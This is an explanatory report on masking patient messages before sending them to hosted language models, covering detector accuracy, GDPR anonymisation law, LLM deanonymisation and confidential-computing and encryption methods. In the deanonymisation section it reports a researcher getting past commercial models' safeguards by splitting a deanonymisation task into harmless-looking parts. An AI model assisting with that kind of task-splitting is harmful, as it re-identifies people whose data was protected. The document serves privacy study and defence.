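Detectors have improved, but their results vary greatly from one kind of text to another. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested several on intensive-care nursing notes whose real identifying details had already been replaced with invented ones. A combination of rules, a clinical name-recognition model and a 26-billion-parameter language model missed 10 of the 889 invented details. It ran on a single workstation, so no text had to leave the building. However, only 54% of the passages it flagged were identifying. Without the name-recognition model, it missed 31 details, but 83% of what it flagged was identifying. An older program based on rules and word lists missed 24, although its developers had built it partly on these notes.

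OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free masking model small enough for a laptop, missed 597 of the 889 at its default settings. OpenAI (2026) reports in the model card that the filter found 98% of the sensitive text in a synthetic benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from what each test counted. OpenAI trained the filter to find dates and places that identify a private person, whereas Burkin used the broader list in the American health-privacy rules, which counts the date of a treatment as an identifier. OpenAI also measured a recall of 79.5% on a set of invented medical and legal questions, which rose to 96% after further training on a tenth of the training examples. It warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". Because recall varies so much between tests, the advertised figure is a poor basis for the clinic's choice of detector.

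*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to find identifying details in 100 real notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Pattern rules found 57% of the details. Adding a general name-recognition model raised this to 77%, but the model also mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names. Large language models found up to 98%.

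Those models still missed local expressions, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH" and the names of its buildings. When the researchers described these in the prompt, one model's misses of this kind fell from 61 to 13. The clinic could do the same with the names of its wards and nearby landmarks. The Houston team used hosted models under a health-data contract, but the clinic would need a local model, because sending unmasked messages to a provider for masking already discloses them.

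The language models also flagged 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them and found that all were genuine. Published recall figures may therefore be too high, because a detail that both the annotators and the detector overlook does not count as a miss.

Marta's message is short, which should help. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), three detectors' combined scores for precision and recall fell by 5–25% as clinical notes got longer. But short notes can be difficult in other ways. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* used real triage notes from a French emergency department, which are the closest of these texts to the clinic's. Local models gave no useful results with prompting alone and had to be trained further on examples.

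Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 13 detectors together and masked everything that any of them flagged. On court judgments, this caught 99.6% of the words in people's names, but a name remained in 47 of 1,268 judgments. It also masked about 15% of the non-identifying words. On German cardiology letters with invented names, the same combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person.

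### Other languages and unusual names

Masking is less reliable outside English. On a collection of news and other texts, Maier and colleagues' 13 detectors caught 98.9% of the identifying words in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic. For people's names, the rates were 99.1%, 93.2% and 87.8%. In OpenAI's own tests of Privacy Filter, recall was 95.6% in English, 79.3% in Russian and 71.5% in Turkish when a phrase such as "my phone number is" came just before the identifying detail.

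A shortage of marked examples explains some of these differences. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) trained detectors for German text. They scored about 0.95 out of 1 on emails and legal documents, which had plenty of marked examples, but lower on clinical text, which had only 1,439 marked details.

Misses may also be more common for some patients than for others at the same clinic. OpenAI warns that its filter can miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. Piotr and Ewa, whose names are ordinary in Poland, might be more exposed in an English-speaking town than a patient called Sarah. The clinic would not see this in its average recall, so it should check recall separately for different groups of names.

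### What masking does to the answers

Masking can also make the model's answers worse, and the effect depends on the task. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' scores on masked and unmasked versions of 11 standard tests. With masking, scores typically fell by less than five percentage points on several tests, including school science and following instructions, but by 22 to 47 points on questions that the model had to answer from supplied documents. Scores rose slightly or stayed the same on a test of common misconceptions. All five models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

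Deußer and colleagues also compared ways of masking on three of the tests. Numbered placeholders, which keep different people distinct, worked much better than replacing everything with "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text was masked made no clear difference.

Masking seems to do the least harm to tasks that depend on the general content of a text. Saha and colleagues trained models to predict from case documents whether a court had found a human-rights violation. The best model scored 0.86 both on the original documents and when typed placeholders replaced names, dates and places. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), neither replacing identifiers with substitutes nor deleting them affected the classification of diagnoses. But *Tau-Eval* (2025) found that anonymising text clearly reduced performance on medical inference, which asks whether one statement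 follows from another, though it had little effect on sentiment analysis.

Models sometimes work better with realistic substitutes than with placeholders. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), answers to prompts with substitutes were 94.9% similar to the answers to the original prompts, compared with 81.6% for placeholders. Maier and colleagues found the opposite when a model classified sections of cardiology letters. Substitutes lowered its score of 0.749 by 0.072, and placeholders lowered it by 0.038. In the same study, medication extraction got slightly worse when the detectors masked aggressively, but not measurably worse when a detail was masked only if most detectors agreed on it. The clinic may have to accept some damage to the text to get higher recall.

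None of these tests involved judging how urgent a patient's message is. For that task, the most serious loss in Marta's masked message is the date of her operation, because "[DATE_1]" hides whether it was last week or last year. If her message arrived on 14 November, the software could replace the date with "11 days ago", which keeps the medical information without stating the date.

Ages need similar care. In one of Saha and colleagues' examples, the detector treats an age as a date, so "a 54-year-old female" becomes "a [DATE] female". If Ewa's age were masked this way, the text would no longer show that she was young when she had her clot, and a clot at a young age makes a family tendency more likely. Replacing an age with a random one can be worse than removing it, because the model then bases its answer on a false age. Places usually matter less, unless the clinic wants to spot an outbreak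 or a patient has just returned from a malaria region.

The clinic can measure the effect by running the same labelled messages through the hosted model with and without masking. The nurse's 100 messages are too few for this, because only 10 are urgent and one extra miss would lower recall by ten percentage points. With 1,000 labelled messages, about 100 would be urgent, and one extra miss would lower recall by one point. A second member of staff could also mark the identifying details in some of these messages to measure the detector's recall on the clinic's own patients' writing.

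## Is a masked text anonymous?

Data-protection law does not apply to anonymous data. If masking made Marta's message anonymous, the clinic could send it to a provider without a processor contract and without following the rules on transfers to the United States. If the message is still personal data, both requirements still apply, however few names are left in it.

The GDPR has a separate term, pseudonymisation, for changing data so that it can be tied to a person only with additional information that is kept separately and protected. The clinic's lookup table of names and placeholders is such information. With the table or its copy of the original message, the clinic can always turn [PERSON_1] back into Marta, so the masked message is personal data for the clinic. The provider has neither. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the same text could be personal for one organisation and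 anonymous for another.

### Deloitte and the missing key

The EU's Court of Justice answered this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank whose shareholders lost their investments. The SRB later invited shareholders and creditors to comment before it decided whether to compensate them. They proved their identity when they registered, then wrote their comments on a separate form. The SRB gave each comment a random code that only it could match to a person, and sent 1,104 comments to Deloitte, the firm that had valued the bank.

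Several people complained to the EDPS that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The SRB replied that Deloitte could not identify anyone and had therefore received no personal data. The EDPS sided with the people who complained, the EU's General Court sided with the SRB, and the EDPS appealed.

The Court of Justice agreed with the SRB that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who holds it, because this depends on whether the holder has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. But the Court ruled against the SRB on its notice. When an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, and at that moment the SRB knew who everyone was. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

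The clinic is in the SRB's position, so it has to name the provider in its privacy notice even if the provider could never work out who Marta is.

### The EDPB's draft test

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn this case law into a test that organisations can apply to their own data. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July as a draft for public consultation, so the details may change.

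An organisation first asks whether the information relates to a person, and then whether that person is identified or identifiable. Marta's message describes her own leg and Ewa's clot, so it relates to both of them.

The EDPB counts people as identified if someone can distinguish them from others in a given context and so treat them differently. In its example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. In Aldermouth, the phrase "the organ builder" is enough by itself to identify someone.

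The chance of identification only has to be insignificant in practice, not zero. A method of identification does not count if it is impossible, would take disproportionate time, money or work, or is forbidden by law. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as earlier breaches in comparable situations. It gives less weight to a ban in a contract, because the parties can change or ignore it. It also warns against arguing that nobody would bother to identify anyone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident.

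The guidelines then set three technical criteria. Data that meets all of them is anonymous.

| Criterion | What it requires | The clinic's masked messages |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of details relates to one person | Not met: only one message comes from an organ builder with a bad calf |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere | Probably not met: a local newspaper or a business website may mention the organ builder |
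| No Inference | Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data | Not met for anyone who can work out who the organ builder is |

The third criterion concerns inferences that are specific and meaningful, since people can draw conclusions from almost any data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests, and if it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. To check the last point, the EDPB suggests removing the person's record, producing the data again and seeing whether the same conclusion still follows. For example, a researcher might learn from the 10,000 messages that patients with a swollen calf after knee surgery are often breathless. That conclusion would still follow without Marta's message, so it is not an inference about her.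 But the conclusion that the organ builder's sister had a clot at 41 depends on her message.

Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to assess it further. It can use the EDPB's simplified approach and ask whether anyone could identify the people concerned. This is cautious and may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, it asks whether each party that might get the data, which can include dishonest employees and criminals as well as the intended recipient, could identify them. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the organisation can easily overlook something that one of the parties knows.

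Free text is hard to anonymise under either approach. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB expects re-identification to work best on records about individuals that contain many precise details. Free text can easily become such a record, because a patient can add a new kind of detail in every sentence, whereas a spreadsheet has a fixed number of columns.

The EDPB also treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless the organisation handles its parts separately. If the clinic sends 10,000 masked messages in one file and a single patient is identifiable, the GDPR covers the whole file. A detector that finds 95% of names and places would still leave far more than one patient identifiable.

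### Why the provider's ignorance may not matter

For the clinic, a short passage about processors matters more than the three criteria. When a company handles data on another organisation's behalf, the EDPB judges whether the data are personal from the other organisation's perspective. In its example, a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for the agency too because the shop can identify its customers. The result can differ when a hospital gives coded patient records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them, because the test is then whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

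A provider that labels the clinic's messages is in the same position as the agency. Under the draft guidelines, Marta's masked message is therefore personal data on the provider's machines, even if nobody there could find out who she is, and the clinic still needs a processor contract.

The EDPB argues for this step from the law's purpose, which is to stop organisations escaping their duties by outsourcing the work. It cites no judgment, and a court could take a narrower view because *EDPS v SRB* focuses on what the recipient can do. But the EDPB's reasoning is persuasive, because a provider with no duties under the GDPR would not have to report a breach to the clinic, the only party that could warn Marta.

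### The fight over the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR itself, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published the proposed wording. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because another organisation could identify the person or a later recipient might be able to.

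The first two parts follow *EDPS v SRB* fairly closely, but the third seems to go beyond it. The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that data is indirectly personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people in it.

Businesses were the main supporters of the revised definition. D9+ Business Federations (2026), writing for federations in 11 countries, called it one of the package's most important simplifications. One reasonable argument for a relative definition is that a company that cannot tell whose data it holds cannot easily answer a person's request for a copy of their data. Another is that organisations have more reason to mask data properly if doing so reduces someone's duties.

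The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. They wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it is not, and expected the negative wording to increase uncertainty. They also objected to a power that would have let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal. IAPP quotes Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), who warned that companies in long processing chains could more easily argue that data was "not personal" from their perspective. This objection is serious because the third part of the wording could let each company in a chain disclaim responsibility for data that the last one could trace to a person.

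National governments removed the new definition from their draft in February. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). France and Poland also welcomed it in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), although Poland remained open to addressing the subject another way.

On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result as a relative definition. Both accounts can be right, because the Court already reads the existing definition as partly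 relative.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an earlier draft of the position from June, shows how far the governments had moved from the Commission's third point. If an organisation passes non-personal data to someone who can identify the people in it, the draft treats the data as personal for both parties. It also calls for EDPB guidance on when pseudonymisation is effective. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), written in June by a supporter of the relative definition, complains that much of the reform had ended up in EDPB guidance and in explanatory recitals, which are not binding in the way the articles are.

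Talks on the final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, though the German objections Rudl describes mainly concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Until the new law passes, the current definition and the Court's reading of it apply.

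The outcome matters less to the clinic than to the provider. The clinic can identify Marta, so it keeps its duties under every version. Under the Commission's wording, a provider could have argued that it held no personal data.

### What a reader can work out

Whether a masked text is legally anonymous depends on whether people can identify someone from it in practice. A detail helps to identify someone if few other people share it, and several ordinary details together can be as revealing as one rare one. Suppose 20,000 people live in a town, 1 in 100 of them had a knee operation this year, and 1 in 200 works in a bakery. If having the operation is unrelated to working in a bakery, about one person fits both descriptions.

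Readers can also work out details that the writer never states. A patient who says she missed an appointment because the ferry was cancelled probably lives on an island or across an estuary. Someone who says her school year sat no exams because of the pandemic has more or less given her age. A masking program that looks for place names and dates will find nothing to remove in either message.

Writing style is another clue to who wrote a text, because habits of spelling, punctuation and word choice remain after software replaces the names. To use this clue, a reader needs other text by the same person, and a message of fewer than 70 words, like Marta's, shows few habits to compare. The risk is greater for someone who has written hundreds of posts under one name and hundreds more under another.

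Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could draw such conclusions cheaply. They collected the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked models to infer eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and location. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Masking the comments with a commercial tool made the models less accurate, but GPT-4 still named the right location more than half the time.

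The test was easier than real life in one respect, because human readers supplied the correct answers by studying the comments, which limited it to attributes that a careful person could infer. Each user had also written about 11 comments on average, while the clinic has one message from Marta. Knowing someone's age, job and town is a step towards identifying them, but not the same as knowing their name.

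In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin and colleagues examined a more direct danger for medical text. Their attacker already knows a few harmless facts about a person, uses them to find that person's masked record, and then reads the rest. In a collection of medical exam cases, a commercial masking tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information. The patients in these cases were not real, and the attacker knew that the right record was in the collection. But a neighbour who knows that Marta builds organs could use a similar method without any software.

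### From attributes to names

AI agents that can search the web have identified people from masked text. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li selected 24 of these interviews and used such agents to link six to particular scientific publications, which in some cases was enough to identify the person interviewed. Li used ordinary commercial models and got around their safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking parts.

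Lermen and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). In one experiment, they removed names and links from the comments of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and gave the comments to an agent. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost a few dollars. The agent identified about 7% of the 125 scientists from their interviews.

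They also built a method for matching two large collections of text. A model first extracts details that could help identify each writer. The software then turns these details into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar. Finally, a model compares the best candidates and either picks one or gives no answer. When matching Hacker News users to about 89,000 LinkedIn profiles, the method found about 45% of the correct matches at 99% precision. An older method that didn't use language models found almost none.

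The option of giving no answer matters for the legal test because the EDPB does not count an attack as effective if the attacker cannot tell which guesses are right. In its example, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot know whose it is. By contrast, an attacker with 99% precision can act on nearly every match.

The results depended heavily on how much each person had written. Lermen and colleagues tried to match users' accounts across different film forums on Reddit. At 90% precision, they matched about 3% of users who had discussed a single film in both places and about 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

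These tests were easier than most real cases. The researchers had to be able to check the answers, so they used Hacker News users who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. Such users are probably less careful than people who want to stay hidden. These users' posting histories were also much longer than one patient message. In the matching experiments, the right person was usually among the candidates, but many of the clinic's patients have never written anything online about their knees.

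In another respect, the clinic's messages are easier to trace. The attacker in the LinkedIn experiment had to search 89,000 people in many countries, but anyone who knows which clinic sent a message can start with the people who live near it.

### Models that test their own masking

The same abilities can help protect a text. Staab and colleagues' *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) uses one model as an attacker and another as an editor. The attacker reads the text, guesses personal attributes and explains which words led to each guess. The editor changes those words as little as it can, and the two steps repeat on the edited text. On Reddit comments and invented profiles, this method protected people better than commercial masking software and damaged the text less. Fifty people who compared the results also preferred the models' versions.

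As with any masking model, the clinic would have to run both of these itself, which has become more practical. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained models with eight billion parameters to do both jobs. On invented profiles, these small models balanced privacy and usefulness about as well as a system based on GPT-4, and they protected privacy better when they checked and revised their own output.

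In Marta's message, the attacker would probably point to the sister's clot and the knee operation as well as the occupation. The clinic would need to tell the editor which medical facts to keep, and could perhaps let it change "my sister had a clot at 41" to "a close relative had a clot before 50".

Passing this kind of test means only that one model failed to guess. A stronger model, or a person who knows the family, may still succeed. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and recommends leaving a safety margin and checking again from time to time. If a later check identifies someone, the clinic can mask new messages more carefully, but it cannot improve the masking of a copy that somebody has already stolen.

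### Who could identify Marta?

Several parties might see the masked message or might recognise Marta in it.

| Party | Access to the masked message | What else it has | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Yes | The original message | None |
| A reviewer at the provider | If the provider keeps the message and flags it | The clinic's name and address, if the account is visible | The contract and the law |
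| A thief who copies the provider's logs | After a successful attack | The web, AI agents and perhaps the account details | Getting into the system |
| Someone who knows Marta | Normally none | Her trade, her operation and her family | No access to the text |

The clinic's account with the provider weakens the masking more than anything left in the message. The software replaced "Aldermouth" with [PLACE_1], but the provider sends its bills to a clinic in Aldermouth. A reviewer who saw both the message and the account details could find Marta's name within a minute by searching for an organ builder there. The clinic can at least keep its own name out of the prompt, so that a thief who gets the text without the account details does not learn the town.

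Even without the town, few people would fit the description in the message. Suppose the country has 300 organ builders and 1% of them have a knee operation in any year. That makes three a year, or about 0.1 in any fortnight, so the message probably singles Marta out as the only one who fits. To name her, a stranger would still need to find out which of the 300 had recently had surgery, and operations are not usually public.

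It can reasonably be argued that the provider could not identify her in the legal sense. Normally nobody there reads the message. An employee who looked her up would break the contract and probably the GDPR as well, having no legal basis for using her health data this way. The provider would be taking a considerable risk for no gain. Deloitte also had detailed text without the key, and the Court accepted that such text might not be personal data for the firm that received it.

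The first argument for the other answer is that the employee needs little effort and no key, special skill or money. The EDPB lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people an organisation may have to consider, and it gives little weight to a lack of motive. A legal ban is unlikely to stop a thief who has already broken the law to get the logs. Marta's message may also be easier to trace than Deloitte's comments, because Aldermouth has only one organ builder, while an opinion about a failed bank could have come from any of thousands of shareholders.

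Under the processor rule in the draft guidelines, the message is personal data during the labelling. The provider's own ability to identify the person matters when it uses the text for its own purposes, such as checking the logs for misuse. In that case, the second argument is stronger for a message like Marta's, but much weaker for one that reads, in full, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" That message may well be anonymous to everyone but the clinic. However, the provider's log contains both kinds of message, and the EDPB would treat the whole log as personal data unless someone separates them.

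The clinic should therefore assume that masked messages are personal data and keep the contract, the legal basis and the transfer rules in place. It should also be careful how it describes the project to patients, because the EDPB does not want organisations to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. "We remove names before sending your message" would be accurate only if the software reliably found them, so "we use software to remove names" is safer.

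Masking is still worthwhile because it limits what a casual reader learns, and a thief would have to investigate patients one at a time instead of searching a list of names. If the occupation were also rewritten, someone who stole Marta's message without the account details would have very little to search for.

The researcher who interviewed Marta about her recovery has a harder problem. In an hour, Marta might mention where she trained, which churches she has worked in and how she hurt her knee, and each detail reduces the number of people she could be. Removing enough of these details to hide her from an agent with a search engine might also remove much of what the researcher wanted to study.

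## Can a provider run a model on text it cannot read?

After masking, the provider can still read about Marta's symptoms and her sister's clot. Encryption keys held by the customer can protect stored logs, but an ordinary model still needs readable text while it runs. Several methods try to let the provider run its model on the text without learning anything from it. They help the clinic only if they work today with a leading model, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell through their APIs.

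### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, the model works on readable text inside a part of the machine that its operator cannot see into. In a common version, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the protected part consists of a virtual machine on an Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) attached to it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has, and the chips encrypt the data they send one another.

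Marta's message would reach the model in five steps:

1. The operator starts the protected virtual machine and loads the software that runs the model.
2. The processor calculates a measurement of that software, a short number that comes out differently if even one instruction changes. It signs the measurement with a key that Intel vouches for. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. The clinic's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value it expects. This check is called attestation.
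4. If everything matches, the clinic's software encrypts the message so that only the protected part can decrypt it, and sends it.
5. The model labels the message inside the protected part, and the label returns in encrypted form.

The clinic's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected part. If it ended at an ordinary web server outside that part, the operator could read the message there.

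The clinic must still trust the chip makers, because their keys make a measurement believable. It must also trust the measured program. A program that copied every message to an outside disk would still have a valid measurement, so the clinic needs someone to publish the code, and outsiders need to be able to build it and get the same measurement.

Physical security matters too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the parts cost less than $1,000. The processors' encryption is deterministic, so the same content in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys. In some cases these included the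 keys that sign measurements, even on fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker could forge a report, so that the clinic's check would succeed even though Marta's message was going to an unprotected machine.

The attack works on current Intel and AMD processors, and it also defeats Nvidia's protection, which relies on Intel's and AMD's. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of what these products protect against.

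That position is awkward for customers, because data centre staff have the easiest access to the servers, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust them. The protection is much better against an administrator working remotely, another customer on the same machine, or a thief who breaks in over the network. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk also lists several software flaws between 2023 and 2025, including one that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD chips. Makers can usually fix such flaws with an update, so the clinic's check should also reject machines without the latest updates.

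The slowdown is modest with well-configured software. Asad and Grunseid measured 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 GPUs, compared with 30–40% with standard software. The arithmetic runs at full speed, and the delay comes from communication, because each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. A test program ran 2.4 times slower when it sent about 181 instructions separately for each step, but only 4% slower when it sent them as one bundle.

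Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in a low figure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, who work for Mozilla, found a larger cost on an older GPU rented from Google Cloud. The first token took 22–28% longer to arrive, and the machine produced 15–17% fewer tokens per second. (They report drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the lower speed rather than the original one.)

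The clinic might see a larger slowdown than average, because Asad and Grunseid found some of the highest penalties on long prompts with short answers, and the model answers the clinic's prompts with a one-word label. Even so, a machine with 40% less throughput would need only an hour and 40 minutes to do what used to take an hour.

In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues named Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Microsoft's Azure and Nvidia's H100 GPU as the most mature offerings of this kind. Apple launched its service in 2024 to run its own models for features on iPhones and Macs. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Both companies designed these services for people using their devices rather than for a clinic with 10,000 messages to label.

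The cloud companies also rent out confidential GPUs, on which customers can load a model of their choice. In practice this means an open-weight model, though it can be a large one. Asad and Grunseid's tests included Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters. The clinic could do this today, and it would remove much of the uncertainty about renting a server whose memory belongs to somebody else, but the clinic would still need a processor contract with the cloud company.

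For the leading closed models, the answer is mostly no. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard API terms limit what the companies store and who may read it, but give customers no measurement to check. Anthropic and Pattern Labs have published a design for confidential inference, not a service. Google announced in 2025 that organisations could run Gemini with this protection on Nvidia hardware in their own data centres, which suits a government department better than a clinic.

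### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption keeps the text encrypted during the calculation, so the clinic doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware to keep the text secret. A toy version with whole numbers shows how encrypted data can be used in a calculation.

The clinic picks a secret number, 1,001. To encrypt 3, it adds a random multiple of the secret, say 7 × 1,001, and gets 7,010. To encrypt 4, it adds 5 × 1,001 and gets 5,009. The provider, who does not know the secret, adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 12,019. The clinic divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, which is 7. Multiplication works too, since 7,010 × 5,009 is 35,113,090, which leaves a remainder of 12.

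Anyone who learned that 7,010 stands for 3 could break this toy scheme by subtracting 3 and looking for the factors of 7,007. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to each number. Multiplying makes the errors grow, so the provider can multiply an encrypted number only a limited number of times before having to refresh it, in a slow step called bootstrapping.

Language models also use operations other than addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials and division that turn scores into probabilities. The usual encryption schemes have to approximate these with long chains of sums and products. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that such operations took more than 70% of the time per generated token in an earlier system. They moved some of these operations to a second encryption scheme that can look up the result in a table.

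Researchers can now run models with seven or eight billion parameters on encrypted text. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) encrypts only the last 128 tokens of a prompt of up to 4,096. This would suit the clinic, whose instruction and invented examples are not secret. *Cachemir* (2026) generates each token faster by reusing stored results from earlier ones. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) packs the numbers together differently, which makes its system 4.5 times as fast as an older design. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that plans how to divide the job among several GPUs.

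Earlier systems need the customer's computer to take part each time the model generates a token. Kanpak and Unat (2026) removed this requirement in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, so the customer can send a prompt and go offline. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters.

| Source | Model | GPUs | Time to process the prompt | Time per generated token |
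|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, slides, 2026 | Llama, 7 or 8 billion | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 s | 1 s |
| *Cachemir*, February 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | One A100 | – | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | One H100 | 366 s | – |
| Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | One A100 | – | 311–407 s |
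| Kanpak and Unat, October 2026 | GPT-2 small, 0.12 billion | One H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |
| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Eight H100s | 25 s | – |

These times are hard to compare, even on the same type of GPU. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt Cachemir's method on their own machine, it took eight to ten minutes per token, compared with the 97 seconds that *Cachemir* reports. The one-second figure is by far the fastest, but it comes from slides with little detail about how the team achieved it.

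The clinic needs only a one-word label, so the time to process the prompt matters most. Marta's message would probably fit into 128 tokens. At 25 seconds each, 10,000 such messages would take about 70 hours on eight H100s, which is slow but may be acceptable for a backlog. However, the clinic could run the same eight-billion-parameter model itself, without encryption, on a single GPU. Encryption would be worth the extra computation for a model too large for the clinic to run, but none of these tests used a model close to that size. No leading provider offers its models with homomorphic encryption, so the clinic cannot use them this way today.

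Fan and colleagues assume that the provider carries out the calculation as agreed. Encryption hides the message from a dishonest provider but does not stop it from running a cheaper model and returning a worse label.

### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation splits every number between computers that belong to different organisations. Suppose the clinic wants to add 41 and 11 without showing either number to anyone. All sums keep only their last two digits. The clinic splits 41 into a random 73 for server A and 68 for server B, because 73 + 68 = 141, which becomes 41. It splits 11 into 25 for A and 86 for B in the same way. Each server sees only its own random-looking numbers. Server A adds its two numbers and gets 98, while server B gets 154 and keeps 54. The clinic adds 98 and 54, gets 152, and keeps 52, the right answer.

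The secret is safe only as long as the two servers do not compare their numbers. Multiplication is also harder than addition, because the servers have to exchange messages to do it, and running a language model takes billions of multiplications. Fan and colleagues consider this traffic the method's main overhead. A table in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) gives times of 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 seconds for BumbleBee, two systems from 2023, each running a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

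Newer systems use GPUs and do part of the work in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) prepares keys before each request, then runs the model on two servers with one GPU each. Its tests used 128-token inputs and included projections for a local network and a slower long-distance one. The long-distance case is more realistic for the clinic, because two companies independent enough to be trusted with half a secret each are unlikely to keep their servers in the same building.

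The clinic can't use this with a leading model either. The model's maker would have to get an outside company or the clinic to run half of every calculation, and rebuild its service to work that way.

### Sending numbers instead of words

Split inference is much faster because it involves no encryption beyond the usual secure connection. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The clinic could run the first few layers of an open-weight model on its own computer and send the resulting numbers, instead of Marta's message, to a host that would run the remaining layers.

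But the host has the same first layers and can use them to recover the text. In most current language models, the numbers for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the host can try possible first tokens until the numbers match those it received, then do the same for the second token, and so on. For a 90-token message and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most about 11.5 million attempts, which is little work for a GPU.

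Attackers can recover text even from far fewer numbers. In 2023, Morris and colleagues exactly reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings, each a single list of numbers representing a whole passage. They also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

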